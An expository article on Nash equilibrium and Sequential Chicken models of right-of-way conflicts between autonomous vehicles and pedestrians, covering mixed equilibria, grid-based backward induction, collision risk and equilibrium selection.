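# Nash equilibrium models of right-of-way conflicts between autonomous vehicles and other road users

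## The crossing conflict and the game theory needed to describe it

The planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that chooses its path and speed. It can treat a parked van or a lamp post as a fixed obstacle, but other people are harder to plan around, especially in a conflict, where two road users will occupy the same space at the same time unless at least one of them changes speed or path. One way to handle conflicts is to use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. Researchers who take this approach model the meeting as a game in which both sides choose a speed at the same moment. They derive the vehicle's behaviour from a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. It remains disputed whether people on real roads behave as the equilibrium predicts, and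 whether a vehicle should.

A driverless car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres short of a spot where people often cross but there is no zebra crossing or signal. A pedestrian 5.6 metres from the same spot is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary adult pace, so both will arrive in four seconds. If the pedestrian waits, the car passes without delay and the pedestrian loses perhaps three seconds. If the car brakes, the car loses time instead. If both hold their speed, they collide. If both slow down, they both lose time and still have to work out who goes first. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018) point out in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* that two polite road users can be almost as dangerous as two dominant ones, because they keep drawing closer while each tries to let the other through.

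### Why predicting the pedestrian is not enough

The pedestrian is watching the car, and will probably walk if it brakes and wait if it does not. The car's planner therefore needs a forecast of the pedestrian's movement to choose a speed, but that forecast depends on the speed it chooses. *CARE* (2026), a paper on robots that work under a human guide, makes the same point, drawing on earlier work on navigation: "different contemplated robot actions may correspond to different human futures." A "predict-then-act" planner ignores this dependence. It forecasts where the pedestrian will be and then plans a path that avoids that place, which works well for a person who will do the same thing whatever the car does. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly every study of robots moving among people before 2010 used this design.

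*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes these consequences for indoor robots and calls them the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains that the robot forecasts each person separately, and that uncertainty grows with every further second of forecast. The regions where people might be therefore expand and soon cover every route through the room.

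Trautman's main theoretical point is that better forecasts would not solve the problem. Even if the planner knew each person's future path exactly, three people walking shoulder to shoulder would still leave no gap, and the robot would have to go all the way round them, though they would have parted to let it through. In one cafeteria run the robot hit a wall while trying to make way. The forecasts leave out how people in a crowd adjust to one another and to the robot. Trautman built a planner that modelled this mutual adjustment and tested it against others over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall. At close to one person per square metre, it did about as well as human operators steering the robot remotely, while a planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

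Writers on road vehicles also use the term "freezing robot problem", but for a somewhat different failure. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, apply it to a robot that makes little or no progress because its safety rules are too cautious. They write that engineers commonly program automated vehicles to yield to pedestrians unconditionally, and that pedestrians quickly learn they can push in front, as people did with automated minibuses in France and Greece. Such a vehicle would freeze even with perfect forecasts, because it would correctly predict that everybody will step out. Trautman's robot could rely on the diners' existing courtesy, but on a road where pedestrians gain nothing by waiting, the vehicle has to give them a reason to wait. Human drivers do this, sometimes by holding their speed or even accelerating.

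Counting on cooperation is also risky. *Learning When to Adapt* (2026) compares robot policies in 30 trials each with virtual pedestrians, only some of whom react to the robot. A naive policy took direct routes and succeeded in only 23 trials, and the paper illustrates one of its routes ending in a collision. A conservative policy made long detours. A third policy, which adjusted its caution to each pedestrian, succeeded in all 30 trials with paths 26% shorter than the conservative policy's, but the experimenters had told it which pedestrians would react, which a car at a crossing would have to work out for itself.

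### Who has priority

Traffic law settles many conflicts in advance. Under Rule H2 in the *Introduction* to Great Britain's Highway Code, added in the revision of 29 January 2022 (DVSA, *Changes to The Highway Code*, 2022), a driver "MUST" give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing and "should" give way to one waiting at it. A driver turning at a junction "should" also give way to anyone on foot who is crossing, or waiting to cross, the road the driver is leaving or entering.

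Breaking a "MUST" rule is a criminal offence. Ignoring a "should" rule does not in itself lead to prosecution, although a court may use the lapse as evidence of liability. Neither kind of rule settles who goes first in the scene above, where the car is driving straight on, away from any junction, towards an unmarked crossing (a place where people cross without a zebra, signal or other marking that gives them priority). Rule H2 gives the pedestrian no priority there. Rule H1 still puts the greatest responsibility on whoever is in charge of the vehicle that can do the most harm, but this is a duty of care and not a rule of priority. The 2022 review *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* lists other places without clear legal priority, including pavements, corridors and pedestrianised areas, which are where delivery robots work.

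### One meeting as a game of Chicken

Without a rule to settle who goes first, the car's software might try to model what the pedestrian expects the car to do, but the pedestrian may be thinking about what the car expects of pedestrians, and so on without end. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (Camara, Bellotto et al., 2020) presents game theory as the way out of this regress. Game theory solves directly for choices that neither side would change given the other's, rather than working through the beliefs one at a time.

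The players in the crossing game are the car and the pedestrian. Each has two actions, "go" (keep moving) and "yield" (slow down and let the other pass). Each combination of actions gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the result is for that player. A car has no preferences, so its designers have to assign its payoffs, normally to reflect the interests of the people inside and outside it. The moves are simultaneous, meaning that each player chooses without having seen the other's choice, even if they act at different moments. In the basic version, both players also know all the payoffs.

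Soni and Fox count payoffs in seconds, using "time as currency", so that lost time and collisions sit on one scale. Let *d* be the delay from yielding. Let *C* be the crash cost, the penalty for a collision, stated as the seconds of delay that a player would accept to avoid it. *C* is much larger than *d*. The car's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian yields |
|---|---|---|
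| **Car goes** | −*C*, −*C* | 0, −*d* |
| **Car yields** | −*d*, 0 | −*d*, −*d* |

The crossing conflict is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but both lose far more if neither swerves.

A strategy is a player's full plan for choosing an action, and a pure strategy is a plan to always choose the same one. A cell is a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if neither player would do better by switching alone. If both go, either can reduce a loss of *C* to a loss of *d* by yielding. If both yield, either can reduce a loss of *d* to zero by going. Neither of these cells is therefore an equilibrium. If the car goes and the pedestrian yields, the car already has its best result, and the pedestrian could only swap a short delay for a collision, so this cell is an equilibrium. The cell in which the pedestrian goes and the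 car yields is also an equilibrium, by the same reasoning with the roles reversed.

The Nash equilibrium condition alone does not determine which of these two outcomes occurs. At a zebra crossing, both parties know that the pedestrian goes first, and once both expect that, neither gains by doing otherwise. At the unmarked crossing, they have no agreed way to choose between the two.

There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy picks among the actions with set probabilities. Suppose the pedestrian goes with probability *q*. If the car yields, it loses *d* whatever the pedestrian does. If the car goes, it loses *C* whenever the pedestrian also goes, and nothing otherwise, for an average loss of *qC*. When *qC* is smaller than *d*, the car should always go, and when it is larger, the car should always yield. Only when the two are equal does the car have no reason to prefer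 either action, and only then is it content to mix them. That gives

*qC* = *d*, so *q* = *d*/*C*.

The same reasoning from the pedestrian's side gives the car the same probability of going.

If *d* = 3 seconds and *C* = 300 seconds, each road user goes with probability 3/300, or 1%. Both go in 1% of 1% of meetings, or one in 10,000. Exactly one goes in just under 2% of meetings, and both yield in the other 98%.

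By those figures, the mixed equilibrium is a poor way to share a road. Each player loses three seconds on average, exactly what they would lose by always yielding, whereas in either pure equilibrium one player loses three seconds and the other loses nothing. A more realistic crash penalty makes collisions much rarer but doesn't help either player get through sooner. Soni and Fox suggest that people would give up something like millions of seconds to avoid a real collision. With *C* at 3 million, each player goes once in a million meetings and both go once in a trillion, so the car and the pedestrian almost always wait for each other. The credible threat that is supposed to unfreeze the vehicle nearly vanishes, at least when each side has only one chance to choose.

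So far both players have had the same costs, which hides whose costs determine each probability. When their costs differ, the pedestrian's probability of going must still make the car indifferent, so it equals the car's delay cost divided by the car's crash cost. Likewise, the car's probability of going equals the pedestrian's delay cost divided by the pedestrian's crash cost. If the pedestrian, being unprotected, has a crash cost of 3,000 seconds while the car's stays at 300, the pedestrian still goes 1% of the time, but the car's probability of going drops from 1% to 0.1%.

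In the mixed equilibrium, the more vulnerable party holds back less, which most people would not expect. Suppose the car kept going 1% of the time. The pedestrian would then lose 30 seconds on average by going and three by yielding, so would never go. The car's best response would be to always go, which gives the pure equilibrium that favours the car. This is awkward for engineers, because to set the car's own probability of going, the planner needs a good estimate of how much an unfamiliar pedestrian minds waiting and fears being hit.

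A mixed equilibrium also doesn't require any individual to act randomly. A car that meets many strangers faces the same odds whether every pedestrian goes 1% of the time or 1% of pedestrians always go and the rest never do. Researchers cannot distinguish these two populations from data on how often people yield unless they observe the same person repeatedly.

### Early game models of traffic

Transport researchers were using games of this kind well before anyone needed them for driverless cars. *A Game Theoretic Model of Road Usage* (1998) adapts Chicken to the decision whether to use a road at all and derives the probability of use from the mixed equilibrium. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, studied a driver joining a motorway and a driver already in the nearest lane. Many earlier studies had considered only how through traffic affects the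 merging car, but Kita observed that the through driver often moves over to make room, so each influences the other. He modelled this as a non-zero-sum game, in which each driver forecasts the other's action and one driver's gain need not be the other's loss, and applied it to videotaped traffic at on-ramps. Pedersen (2001), in *A Game Theoretical Approach to Road Safety*, compared games between drivers, pedestrians and others according to who moves first. Merging remains a standard test case, and Wang, Wang and He (2026), in *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, still use two players, the mainline driver and the ramp driver.

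Citing Rune Elvik's 2014 survey, *A review of game-theoretic models of road user behaviour*, Camara and colleagues wrote in 2018 that models of two road users meeting had mostly been single-shot games, in which each side decides once, with Kita's merging model among the few exceptions. A single decision poorly describes the four seconds before our car and pedestrian meet, because either can slow down, see what the other does and decide again. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models this case as a game called Sequential Chicken, in which the two players choose again at every step of the approach.

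## How a crossing becomes a series of simultaneous choices

In the single game, two players who both yield lose only a few seconds. In Sequential Chicken, yielding only means slowing down, so two players who both yield are still heading for the same spot and are now closer to it. They keep choosing until one of them gets through or they collide. Fox and colleagues presented the model in March 2018 as a basic framework for others to extend. The same mathematics covers either two vehicles at a junction without signs or a vehicle and a pedestrian at an unmarked crossing.

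### The grid and the rules

The model divides each player's path into squares and numbers them by their distance from the crossing point, which is square 0. The state of the game is a pair (*y*, *x*), where *y* is the car's square and *x* is the pedestrian's. On each turn, both players choose at the same time between SLOW, which moves them one square, and FAST, which moves them two. Camara and colleagues liken this to a board game in which both players pick a move in secret and reveal it together before moving their pieces.

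The car's squares and the pedestrian's can differ in length. The car and the pedestrian from the previous section are each four seconds from the crossing point. If a turn lasts one second and their current speeds count as FAST, the car's squares are 5 metres long, the pedestrian's are 0.7 metres long, and each player starts eight squares away. Players with the same number of squares left are tied, because they will arrive together if both stay FAST.

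Two costs determine how the players act. Each turn spent on the way costs a player the same amount, and both players incur the crash cost if they are ever in squares 0 or 1 at the same time. Soni and Fox explain that the crash zone has two squares because a FAST move could jump over a single one, letting the players pass through each other. They add that sharing this zone can represent one player coming uncomfortably close to the other, not only physical contact. Only the ratio of the two costs affects how anyone should play, because multiplying both by the same factor doesn't change how SLOW compares with FAST.

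In the model, the players cannot steer around each other or stop, since SLOW is the lowest speed. They also cannot wave, flash their lights or sound a horn, so each learns about the other only by watching the other's position. Camara, Cosar and colleagues, in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*, also assume that both players have the same costs and both know it, which gives them the same optimal strategy. Camara and Fox, in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, explain that they kept space and time in discrete steps so that the model would be simple enough for a computer to solve.

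### Solving the game from the end

The value of a state is the average payoff that each player can expect from there on if both play their equilibrium strategies. The model calculates it from the values of the four states that the players could reach next:

| From state (*y*, *x*) | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Car SLOW** | value of (*y*−1, *x*−1) | value of (*y*−1, *x*−2) |
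| **Car FAST** | value of (*y*−2, *x*−1) | value of (*y*−2, *x*−2) |

Subtracting the delay penalty for one turn from each entry makes the table a 2×2 game like the one in the previous section. The value of (*y*, *x*) to each player is their payoff at this game's Nash equilibrium. The published formula also includes the turn number and subtracts the penalty for the whole journey time at the end. Because every turn of delay carries the same penalty, the turns already taken cannot change the best next move, and Camara and colleagues drop the turn number, calling this a mild approximation.

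Every move takes a player at least one square forward, so the game has to end. Its last states are easy to value because either a player is clear or both have crashed. Backward induction starts from those states and works back through earlier ones, using each finished value in the next table. Soni and Fox's vehicle software does the whole calculation when it starts up, which takes several seconds. During an encounter, it looks up the current state every half second and chooses SLOW or FAST at random with the listed probabilities.

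In a stochastic game, the current state and all the players' actions determine the payoffs and the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. Sequential Chicken is a simple stochastic game because the result of each move is certain, and chance enters only through the players' mixed strategies.

Backward induction is more familiar from games in which players take turns. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) uses it this way to model a pedestrian deciding whether to jaywalk in front of an oncoming vehicle. The pedestrian's payoff for crossing is the car's arrival time minus the crossing time of about 2.67 seconds, so it is negative if they collide. Fox and colleagues object to modeling this conflict with alternating moves, because whoever moves first can go ahead and the other, having seen this, gives way. The order of play then determines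 who yields, which the model was supposed to work out.

### A worked example

Suppose that each turn carries a penalty of 1 and a collision a penalty of 100, and that a player is clear once past square 0. Two players who are both two squares away will collide whatever they choose, because SLOW takes a player to square 1, FAST takes a player to square 0, and both are crash squares. Each player's total penalty is 101, with 1 for one more turn and 100 for the crash.

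Now put both players three squares away. If both go FAST they land together on square 1 and lose 101. If both go SLOW they reach the hopeless position at two squares, and with the extra turn they lose 102. If one goes FAST and the other SLOW, the faster player lands on square 1 and is clear on the next turn, for a loss of 2. The slower player gets through one turn later and loses 3. With the car's payoff first, the table is:

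| Both three squares away | Pedestrian FAST | Pedestrian SLOW |
|---|---|---|
| **Car FAST** | −101, −101 | −2, −3 |
| **Car SLOW** | −3, −2 | −102, −102 |

Like the single game, this one has two pure equilibria, in each of which a particular player always goes first, and one mixed equilibrium. Because the costs are equal and no rule gives either player priority, the model uses the mixed equilibrium, a choice the next section examines. Let *p* be the pedestrian's probability of going FAST. The car's average payoff is −101*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from FAST and −3*p* − 102(1 − *p*) from SLOW. These are equal when 198*p* = 100, so *p* is 0.505, and the value of the state is −52 for each player.

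The two players collide if they make the same choice, which happens about half the time. A collision is almost equally disastrous whether both choose FAST or both choose SLOW, so each player wants only to do the opposite of the other. Neither knows what the other will do, and neither can do better than toss a coin.

One more square of distance reduces the expected loss. From four squares away, two FAST moves lead to the lost position at two squares, for a total loss of 102 each. Two SLOW moves lead to the state just solved, for a loss of 1 + 52 = 53 each. If only one player goes SLOW, that player loses 4 and the other loses 3. If each player goes FAST with probability *p*, FAST and SLOW are equally good when 148*p* = 50, so *p* is 0.338 and each player's expected loss is about 36.4. Both players go FAST with probability 0.338², or 11%. Both go SLOW 44% of the time, and half of those cases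 still end in a crash, so the total chance of a crash is one third.

The players favour SLOW here because a second chance makes mutual yielding only about half as bad as mutual FAST. In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles*, Camara, Cosar and colleagues (2020) observed pairs of volunteers walking towards the same point. Sometimes both tried to yield at once and had to keep negotiating.

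### How the contest ends

If only one player chooses SLOW, the other moves a square ahead and should then go FAST. The player behind cannot catch up safely, and neither has any reason to randomise. Soni and Fox describe both players as moving FAST for the rest of the encounter, with the one who did not yield passing first. This description needs a slight correction on the small grid. If the car is two squares away and the pedestrian three, they will land on squares 0 and 1 if both go FAST, which counts as a crash, so the pedestrian has to go SLOW once more. Either way, the player who yielded gets through one turn after the other.

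A stubborn pedestrian might try to prevent this by threatening to walk into the car if it gets ahead. A car that believed the threat would hold back, and since the pedestrian would then never have to carry it out, a plan containing the threat can satisfy the Nash condition. But a pedestrian three squares away, with the car at two, would lose 101 by walking on and only 3 by slowing down, so a rational pedestrian would slow down. Game theorists exclude empty threats by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies are an equilibrium from every state that could arise, including states that the players never reach. Backward induction produces this automatically because it solves every state as though play started there.

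The threat that remains in Sequential Chicken is different because neither player has to carry out a plan they would rather drop. At three squares, for example, a player who goes FAST half the time loses nothing on average by doing so, given how the other plays.

### What extra distance buys

The same arithmetic works at any distance. These are the results for tied players with a crash cost of 100 turns:

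| Squares away (both players) | Chance that each goes SLOW this turn | Chance of an eventual collision |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9% | 0.45% |
| 14 | 25% | 0.54% |
| 12 | 42% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 53% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 58% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 61% | 13% |
| 5 | 59% | 20% |
| 4 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 49% | 50% |

The risk of a crash drops steeply with distance because each extra turn gives the players another opportunity to make different choices. Close to the crossing, the chances are almost exactly 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/8, and the next is close to 1/13. The denominators are Fibonacci numbers. This pattern follows from the payoffs if the crash cost is so large that a turn's delay hardly matters, and a lone yield is counted as costing nothing. Let *A* be the average loss after both go FAST and *B* the average loss after both go SLOW. FAST and SLOW are equally good when *pA* = (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the probability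 that the other player goes FAST. The average loss is then *AB*/(*A* + *B*), whose reciprocal is 1/*A* + 1/*B*. Since *A* comes from the state two squares nearer and *B* from the state one square nearer, each new denominator is the sum of the previous two.

Soni and Fox report a smoother pattern than the one in the table. They find that the chance of yielding on any one turn rises gradually towards one half as the players approach, while the chance that a player has already yielded climbs towards 1 but never reaches it. In the table, the per-turn chance rises from 9% at sixteen squares to 53% at ten, but then reaches 66% at four squares and drops back to one half at three. Near the crossing, a single square is a large part of the remaining distance, and the players keep more room if both slow down than if both speed up, until this advantage disappears at three squares.

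Players gain almost nothing by starting more than sixteen squares away. The chance of a collision levels off at 0.3% or 0.4%, depending on whether the starting number is odd or even, because both players go FAST nearly every turn until they are close enough to risk colliding. Each player expects to arrive about one turn later than on an empty road, which is the same delay the loser of the contest faces, so the drawback of the single game's mixed equilibrium remains.

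The single game almost always left both players waiting, with one collision in 10,000 meetings. When the players start sixteen squares away, Sequential Chicken has about 45 collisions in 10,000 meetings, and somebody gets through in all the others. Letting the players choose repeatedly restores the threat that nearly disappeared from the single game, but it makes collisions much more likely.

### How much the answer depends on the squares

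The car and pedestrian in the previous section were eight squares away because a turn lasted one second. The table gives them a 4.8% chance of colliding. Raising the crash penalty from 100 seconds to a million barely changes this, because so close to the crossing the risk depends almost entirely on how many choices the players have left. Real pedestrians would not accept a 4.8% chance of being hit by a car that is still four seconds away.

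Halving the turn length to half a second doesn't change the meeting itself, but the two players are now sixteen squares from the crossing and have twice as many chances to make different choices. With the crash cost still at 100 seconds, now 200 turns, the chance of a collision drops to about 0.25%. A higher crash cost can lower it further, but never below about one in 987, the sixteenth Fibonacci number. With quarter-second turns, the limit is roughly one in 2.2 million. The choice of turn length therefore changes the predicted chance of a collision by several orders of magnitude, even though turns can't be observed in traffic.

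Soni and Fox write that sufficiently small squares and short turns let the model approximate a continuous range of positions and speeds. They are right about speeds, since a player can alternate SLOW and FAST to average any speed in between. But smaller squares and shorter turns also shrink the crash zone, which is always two squares deep, and the loser's delay, which is always one turn. With half-second turns the loser gives up half a second, but a real pedestrian who waits for a car to pass loses a few seconds however short the model's turns are. A modeller who wants a fine grid should also make the crash zone more squares deep, so that it stays the size of a car or a person.

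The published experiments have used very fine grids. Camara and colleagues, studying walking volunteers, divided the floor into squares of about 0.1 metres and time into turns of 0.09 seconds, and counted a step as FAST if it was quicker than one metre per second. A two-square crash zone on that grid is about 20 centimetres deep, less than the width of a person. *Towards game theoretic AV controllers* (Camara, Dickinson and colleagues, 2019) used even shorter turns in virtual reality, where a simulated car made a new decision every 0.02 seconds. The car started 40 metres from the crossing, drove at either 30 or 15 kilometres per hour and never stopped. At the higher speed it covered 17 centimetres per turn.

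A computer can make a new choice on every 0.02-second turn, but a person needs roughly a fifth of a second to react to something they see, so the pedestrian's choice on any turn reflects where the car was about ten turns earlier. The assumption that neither player sees the other's current move is therefore realistic, but the assumption that both know the current state is not.

Soni and Fox acknowledge a problem with very small squares. If the players knew each other's positions and speeds exactly, one would always be slightly nearer, the model would let that player cross first, and the game would never be played. Soni and Fox suggest that people do hesitate at crossings because neither person can judge the other's position that precisely. On this reading, the size of a square represents the uncertainty in what people perceive. Soni and Fox chose their squares by hand, small enough to show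 the shape of the yielding curve and large enough that both players were sometimes in the same one. They suggest that a more rigorous model would use probabilities for perception instead. Until someone builds that model, it is hard to say what the risk figures from any particular grid mean.

### Whether some risk of collision is unavoidable

The best-known result of the 2018 paper is that optimal play must include a non-zero chance of a collision. Fox and colleagues state that this holds when position is the only signal of intent. Camara and colleagues argue that the best strategies involve chance because predictable players could each know the other's move in advance and exploit it. This is not quite right in general, because when the car always goes and the pedestrian always waits, both are predictable and neither can gain from knowing the other's move.

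A better argument starts from the symmetry of the game. Suppose the pedestrian is certain to yield in time. The car then has no reason ever to yield, because it can hold its speed and get through without delay. If both players follow the same strategy, the pedestrian has no reason to yield either, and they crash. In any equilibrium where both play the same way, each must therefore leave the other in some doubt about whether it will yield, which creates a chance that neither does. This argument does not depend on squares or turns, so the grid affects the size of the risk but does not create it.

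It also answers an objection that Fox and colleagues raise against themselves and name after Zeno's paradox. The objection is that two players could make each turn half as long as the one before, fitting infinitely many turns into the time left, so they would be bound to choose differently eventually and never collide. Fox and colleagues leave the formal analysis to future work and reply only that any person or machine has some limit on how fast it can compute. A stronger reply is that if one player were bound to yield eventually, a player who never yielded would be bound to win, so neither would yield.

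The symmetry argument depends on three conditions: both sides use the same strategy, each loses something by yielding, and a crash is the only risk in refusing to yield. Traffic often violates at least one of them. A zebra crossing, or a signal that both can see, violates the first by giving the players different roles. If a traffic light is green for the car and red for the pedestrian, each does best to obey as long as the other does, and the risk of a collision in the model is zero. Signals that the players send each other are less reliable, since a pedestrian who wants to go first has a reason to look determined whether or not they are. For automated vehicles, Fox and colleagues suggest radio messages between cars, and virtual currencies with which one car could pay another to give way.

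Stopping affects the last condition, the fear of a crash. Two road users who have both stopped lose time until one of them moves, so delay can partly replace the crash penalty in the grid. Fox and colleagues describe a busy motorway merge, where the car on the slip road and the cars already on the motorway may all slow towards a halt. They suggest that this might converge safely with a continuous range of speeds, but they still hold that there must be a credible threat of some collision, or other people could take advantage of the automated vehicle every time.

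In the worked example, two players at two squares were certain to crash because they could not stop. Adding a third action, STOP, in which a player stays in place and loses a turn, reduces the chance of a crash to about 5%. If one goes while the other stops, they lose 2 and 3 as before, and if both go they lose 101. If both stop, they face the same choice again, having lost a turn. In the mixed equilibrium, each goes with a probability *p* of about 10% per turn, which solves 99*p*² = 1. Somebody usually moves after about five turns, and each player loses 12 turns on average.

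So stopping removes most of the danger in this small case, though it adds a good deal of waiting. The remaining 5% is partly an effect of the grid again, because at two squares a single step takes a player all the way into the crash zone. A real car creeping forward at walking pace can usually stop again before it touches anyone. I think the usual summary therefore overstates the result. Two identical strangers who can neither stop nor signal must sometimes collide, but a car that can stop gently may be able to negotiate mostly by waiting.

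Soni and Fox explain that the model nevertheless excludes stopping to ensure that the solution is finite. With STOP available, backward induction has no last turn to start from. The calculation above avoids this difficulty only because two players who have both stopped face the same choice as before, so the same value appears on both sides of the equation. The difficulty is general, and *The risk of divergence* (2015) shows that in infinite games with sequential moves, rational players may have strategies under which play never ends.

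### The people in the model

Some of the limits that Fox and colleagues list concern the players rather than the road. Real drivers do not know one another's payoffs and have to infer them during the encounter. They may use the other car's model, age, colour, cleanliness and position in the lane, the driver's face and gestures, or horn and headlight signals. The model also assumes that each second of delay is equally bad. A pedestrian running for a train may not mind waiting ten seconds but mind the eleventh very much, and then the time already spent does affect the best next move. Traffic law, and the embarrassment or legal trouble of being caught on camera breaking it, would also change the payoffs.

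The assumption of equal costs is the least convincing one for a car and a pedestrian. Soni and Fox say that the model extends to players of different strengths, and that a car facing a weaker pedestrian becomes less likely to yield while the pedestrian's chances of yielding stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium of the single game, by contrast, when the car has less to lose in a crash, the pedestrian goes more often and the car's chances of yielding do not change. The two accounts probably describe different equilibria of the same game. If so, a planner that will face pedestrians needs to know which equilibrium they will play.

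## Which equilibrium to play when there are several

The three equilibria of the crossing game are "car first", "pedestrian first" and the mixed one. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, but each road user controls only one of the two. If the car plays its half of one equilibrium and the pedestrian plays half of another, the result can be a pair that neither wanted. This table gives the chance of a collision for each combination in the single game, with a delay of 3 seconds and a crash cost of 300:

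| | Pedestrian plays "car first" (yields) | Pedestrian plays "pedestrian first" (goes) | Pedestrian plays mixed (goes 1% of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car plays "car first" (goes)** | 0 | 100% | 1% |
| **Car plays "pedestrian first" (yields)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Car plays mixed (goes 1% of the time)** | 0 | 1% | 0.01% |

The worst mismatch occurs when both road users think they have priority. If each thinks the other has priority, both lose time waiting.

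Equilibrium selection is the rule by which players settle on one equilibrium when a game has several. People who deal with each other regularly can base the choice on their past encounters. The 4brad blog post *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* describes the best-known strategy for repeated games, tit for tat, in which a player cooperates by default and stops when the other side does. Tit for tat only works if the two players meet again. Fox and colleagues point out that a vehicle has to choose among equilibria in real time "with no history", unlike the players in most economic applications.

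Earlier traffic models could mostly leave open which equilibrium to play, but an autonomous vehicle's planner has to output one speed. Camara and colleagues explain that transport researchers wanted to describe traffic flows, for which any equilibrium would do, and that one model left the choice to "local social norms".

A car may never meet the same pedestrian twice, but the pedestrian may have met twenty cars from the same fleet and know from that history what the next one will do. The fleet's operator is then playing a repeated game.

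### Meta-strategy convergence

Fox and colleagues' selection rule is called meta-strategy convergence. As Camara and colleagues summarise it, the planner goes through these steps for each table of payoffs:

1. Find all the equilibria.
2. Where possible, remove the dominated ones (another equilibrium is better for the players) and the asymmetric ones (the two players use different strategies).
3. Mix the strategies from the remaining equilibria with equal weights. The mixture is not usually an equilibrium itself.
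4. Starting from this mixture, run fictitious play until it settles on a single equilibrium.

Fictitious play is a learning process in which each player, in every round, chooses the best response to the frequencies with which the other has played each action so far (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013, *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play*). Here the planner's software simulates all the rounds before the car moves.

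In the tied game, step 2 can leave only the mixed equilibrium, because it removes both pure equilibria, which are asymmetric. But the mixed equilibrium is also dominated, because each player loses 3 seconds in it, while only one player does in a pure equilibrium. A planner that removed dominated equilibria first would therefore discard the mixed equilibrium and keep the two pure ones.

Fictitious play makes this ambiguity harmless as long as the players have equal costs. Suppose the two pure equilibria remain and the players start from an equal mix of them, in which each goes half the time. This counts as two past rounds, one "go" and one "yield". Going then costs 150 seconds on average and yielding costs 3, so both players yield until the share of "go" in the record drops below 1%, which takes 99 rounds. Then both go at once, the share rises to about 2%, and both yield for another hundred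 rounds or so. The share settles at 1%, which is the mixed equilibrium. Because both players start from the same belief and face the same costs, they always make the same choice, so one never goes while the other yields.

Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, note that such learning processes often converge only in this averaged sense. In every round above, the two imaginary players either collided or both waited. The planner must discard that sequence and draw the car's action at random, using only the frequencies.

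Brandt and colleagues also note that if the frequencies converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium. Berger (2006) recounts that Miyazawa proved convergence for games with two actions per player, while Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the players' beliefs never settle. Every table in Sequential Chicken has two actions per player, so fictitious play converges there. If a modeller added STOP as a third action, Miyazawa's result would no longer cover the game, though fictitious play might still converge.

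### Whether two strangers would agree

Fox and colleagues argue that two rational players should arrive at the mixed equilibrium without communicating. The argument is strongest when both players have the same costs and are equally far away. The payoffs then don't distinguish the players, so a rule such as "the car goes first" has to use information from outside the game. If both players reason in the same way from the payoffs alone, they must choose the same strategy, which happens only in the mixed equilibrium.

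The argument assumes that the other side reasons the same way, and even another engineer might not. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) extends software for checking games, with traffic scenarios among its cases, and chooses the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the crossing game, the two players lose 3 seconds in total under each pure equilibrium and 6 under the mixed one. The rule therefore rejects the mixed equilibrium, which meta-strategy convergence selects, and cannot choose between the two pure ones because their totals are equal.

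A pedestrian with a second or two to decide is even less likely to follow the same steps. If pedestrians always wait, a car that goes only 1% of the time loses 2.97 seconds on average, when it could lose none by always going. If pedestrians go 2% of the time, the car's best response is to always yield. The mixed strategy is never the only best response, since even when the other side mixes in exactly the right proportion, it is one of several.

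It is also odd for two rational players to agree on the worst of the three equilibria. Three squares from the crossing on the Sequential Chicken grid, each player loses 52 in the mixed equilibrium. Both would prefer any rule that told them who goes first, even one that always favoured the other player, because they would then lose only 3.

### Cues that both can see

A correlated equilibrium, which the mathematician Robert Aumann described in 1974, formalises such a rule. A signal recommends an action to each player, and neither gains by disobeying as long as the other obeys. Suppose a light at the crossing lets the car or the pedestrian go first with equal probability. Each player then loses 1.5 seconds on average, half as much as in the mixed equilibrium, and they never collide.

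Correlated equilibria can also use private signals, so that a player told to yield doesn't know whether the other was told to go. In some versions of Chicken, private signals make both players better off because backing down together is a good result. At a crossing, both yielding would only waste time, so a signal that both can see works best.

A zebra crossing, a local custom or the order of arrival can serve as the signal, just as a traffic light can. The University of Maryland's *Algorithm helps autonomous vehicles navigate common tricky traffic situations* describes "first-in-first-out" as the rule most familiar to drivers. The algorithm it covers, GamePlan, instead estimates how impatient each driver is from how they drive and lets the more impatient ones go first. Order of arrival is a poor signal when players arrive together, which is when they most need one. Impatience may settle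 who goes first in such a tie, but only if the players all judge it the same way.

It is unclear how easily people find such cues by themselves. In a laboratory study of Chicken, Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) note that most earlier experiments on correlated equilibrium gave players an outside signal or let them communicate. In the theory behind their own experiment, players who adjust to past regrets can approach a correlated equilibrium without a signal, but only on average over many rounds. Pedestrians may have learned their customs this way over years of crossing roads. Either autonomous vehicles have to fit into those customs or new ones have to form.

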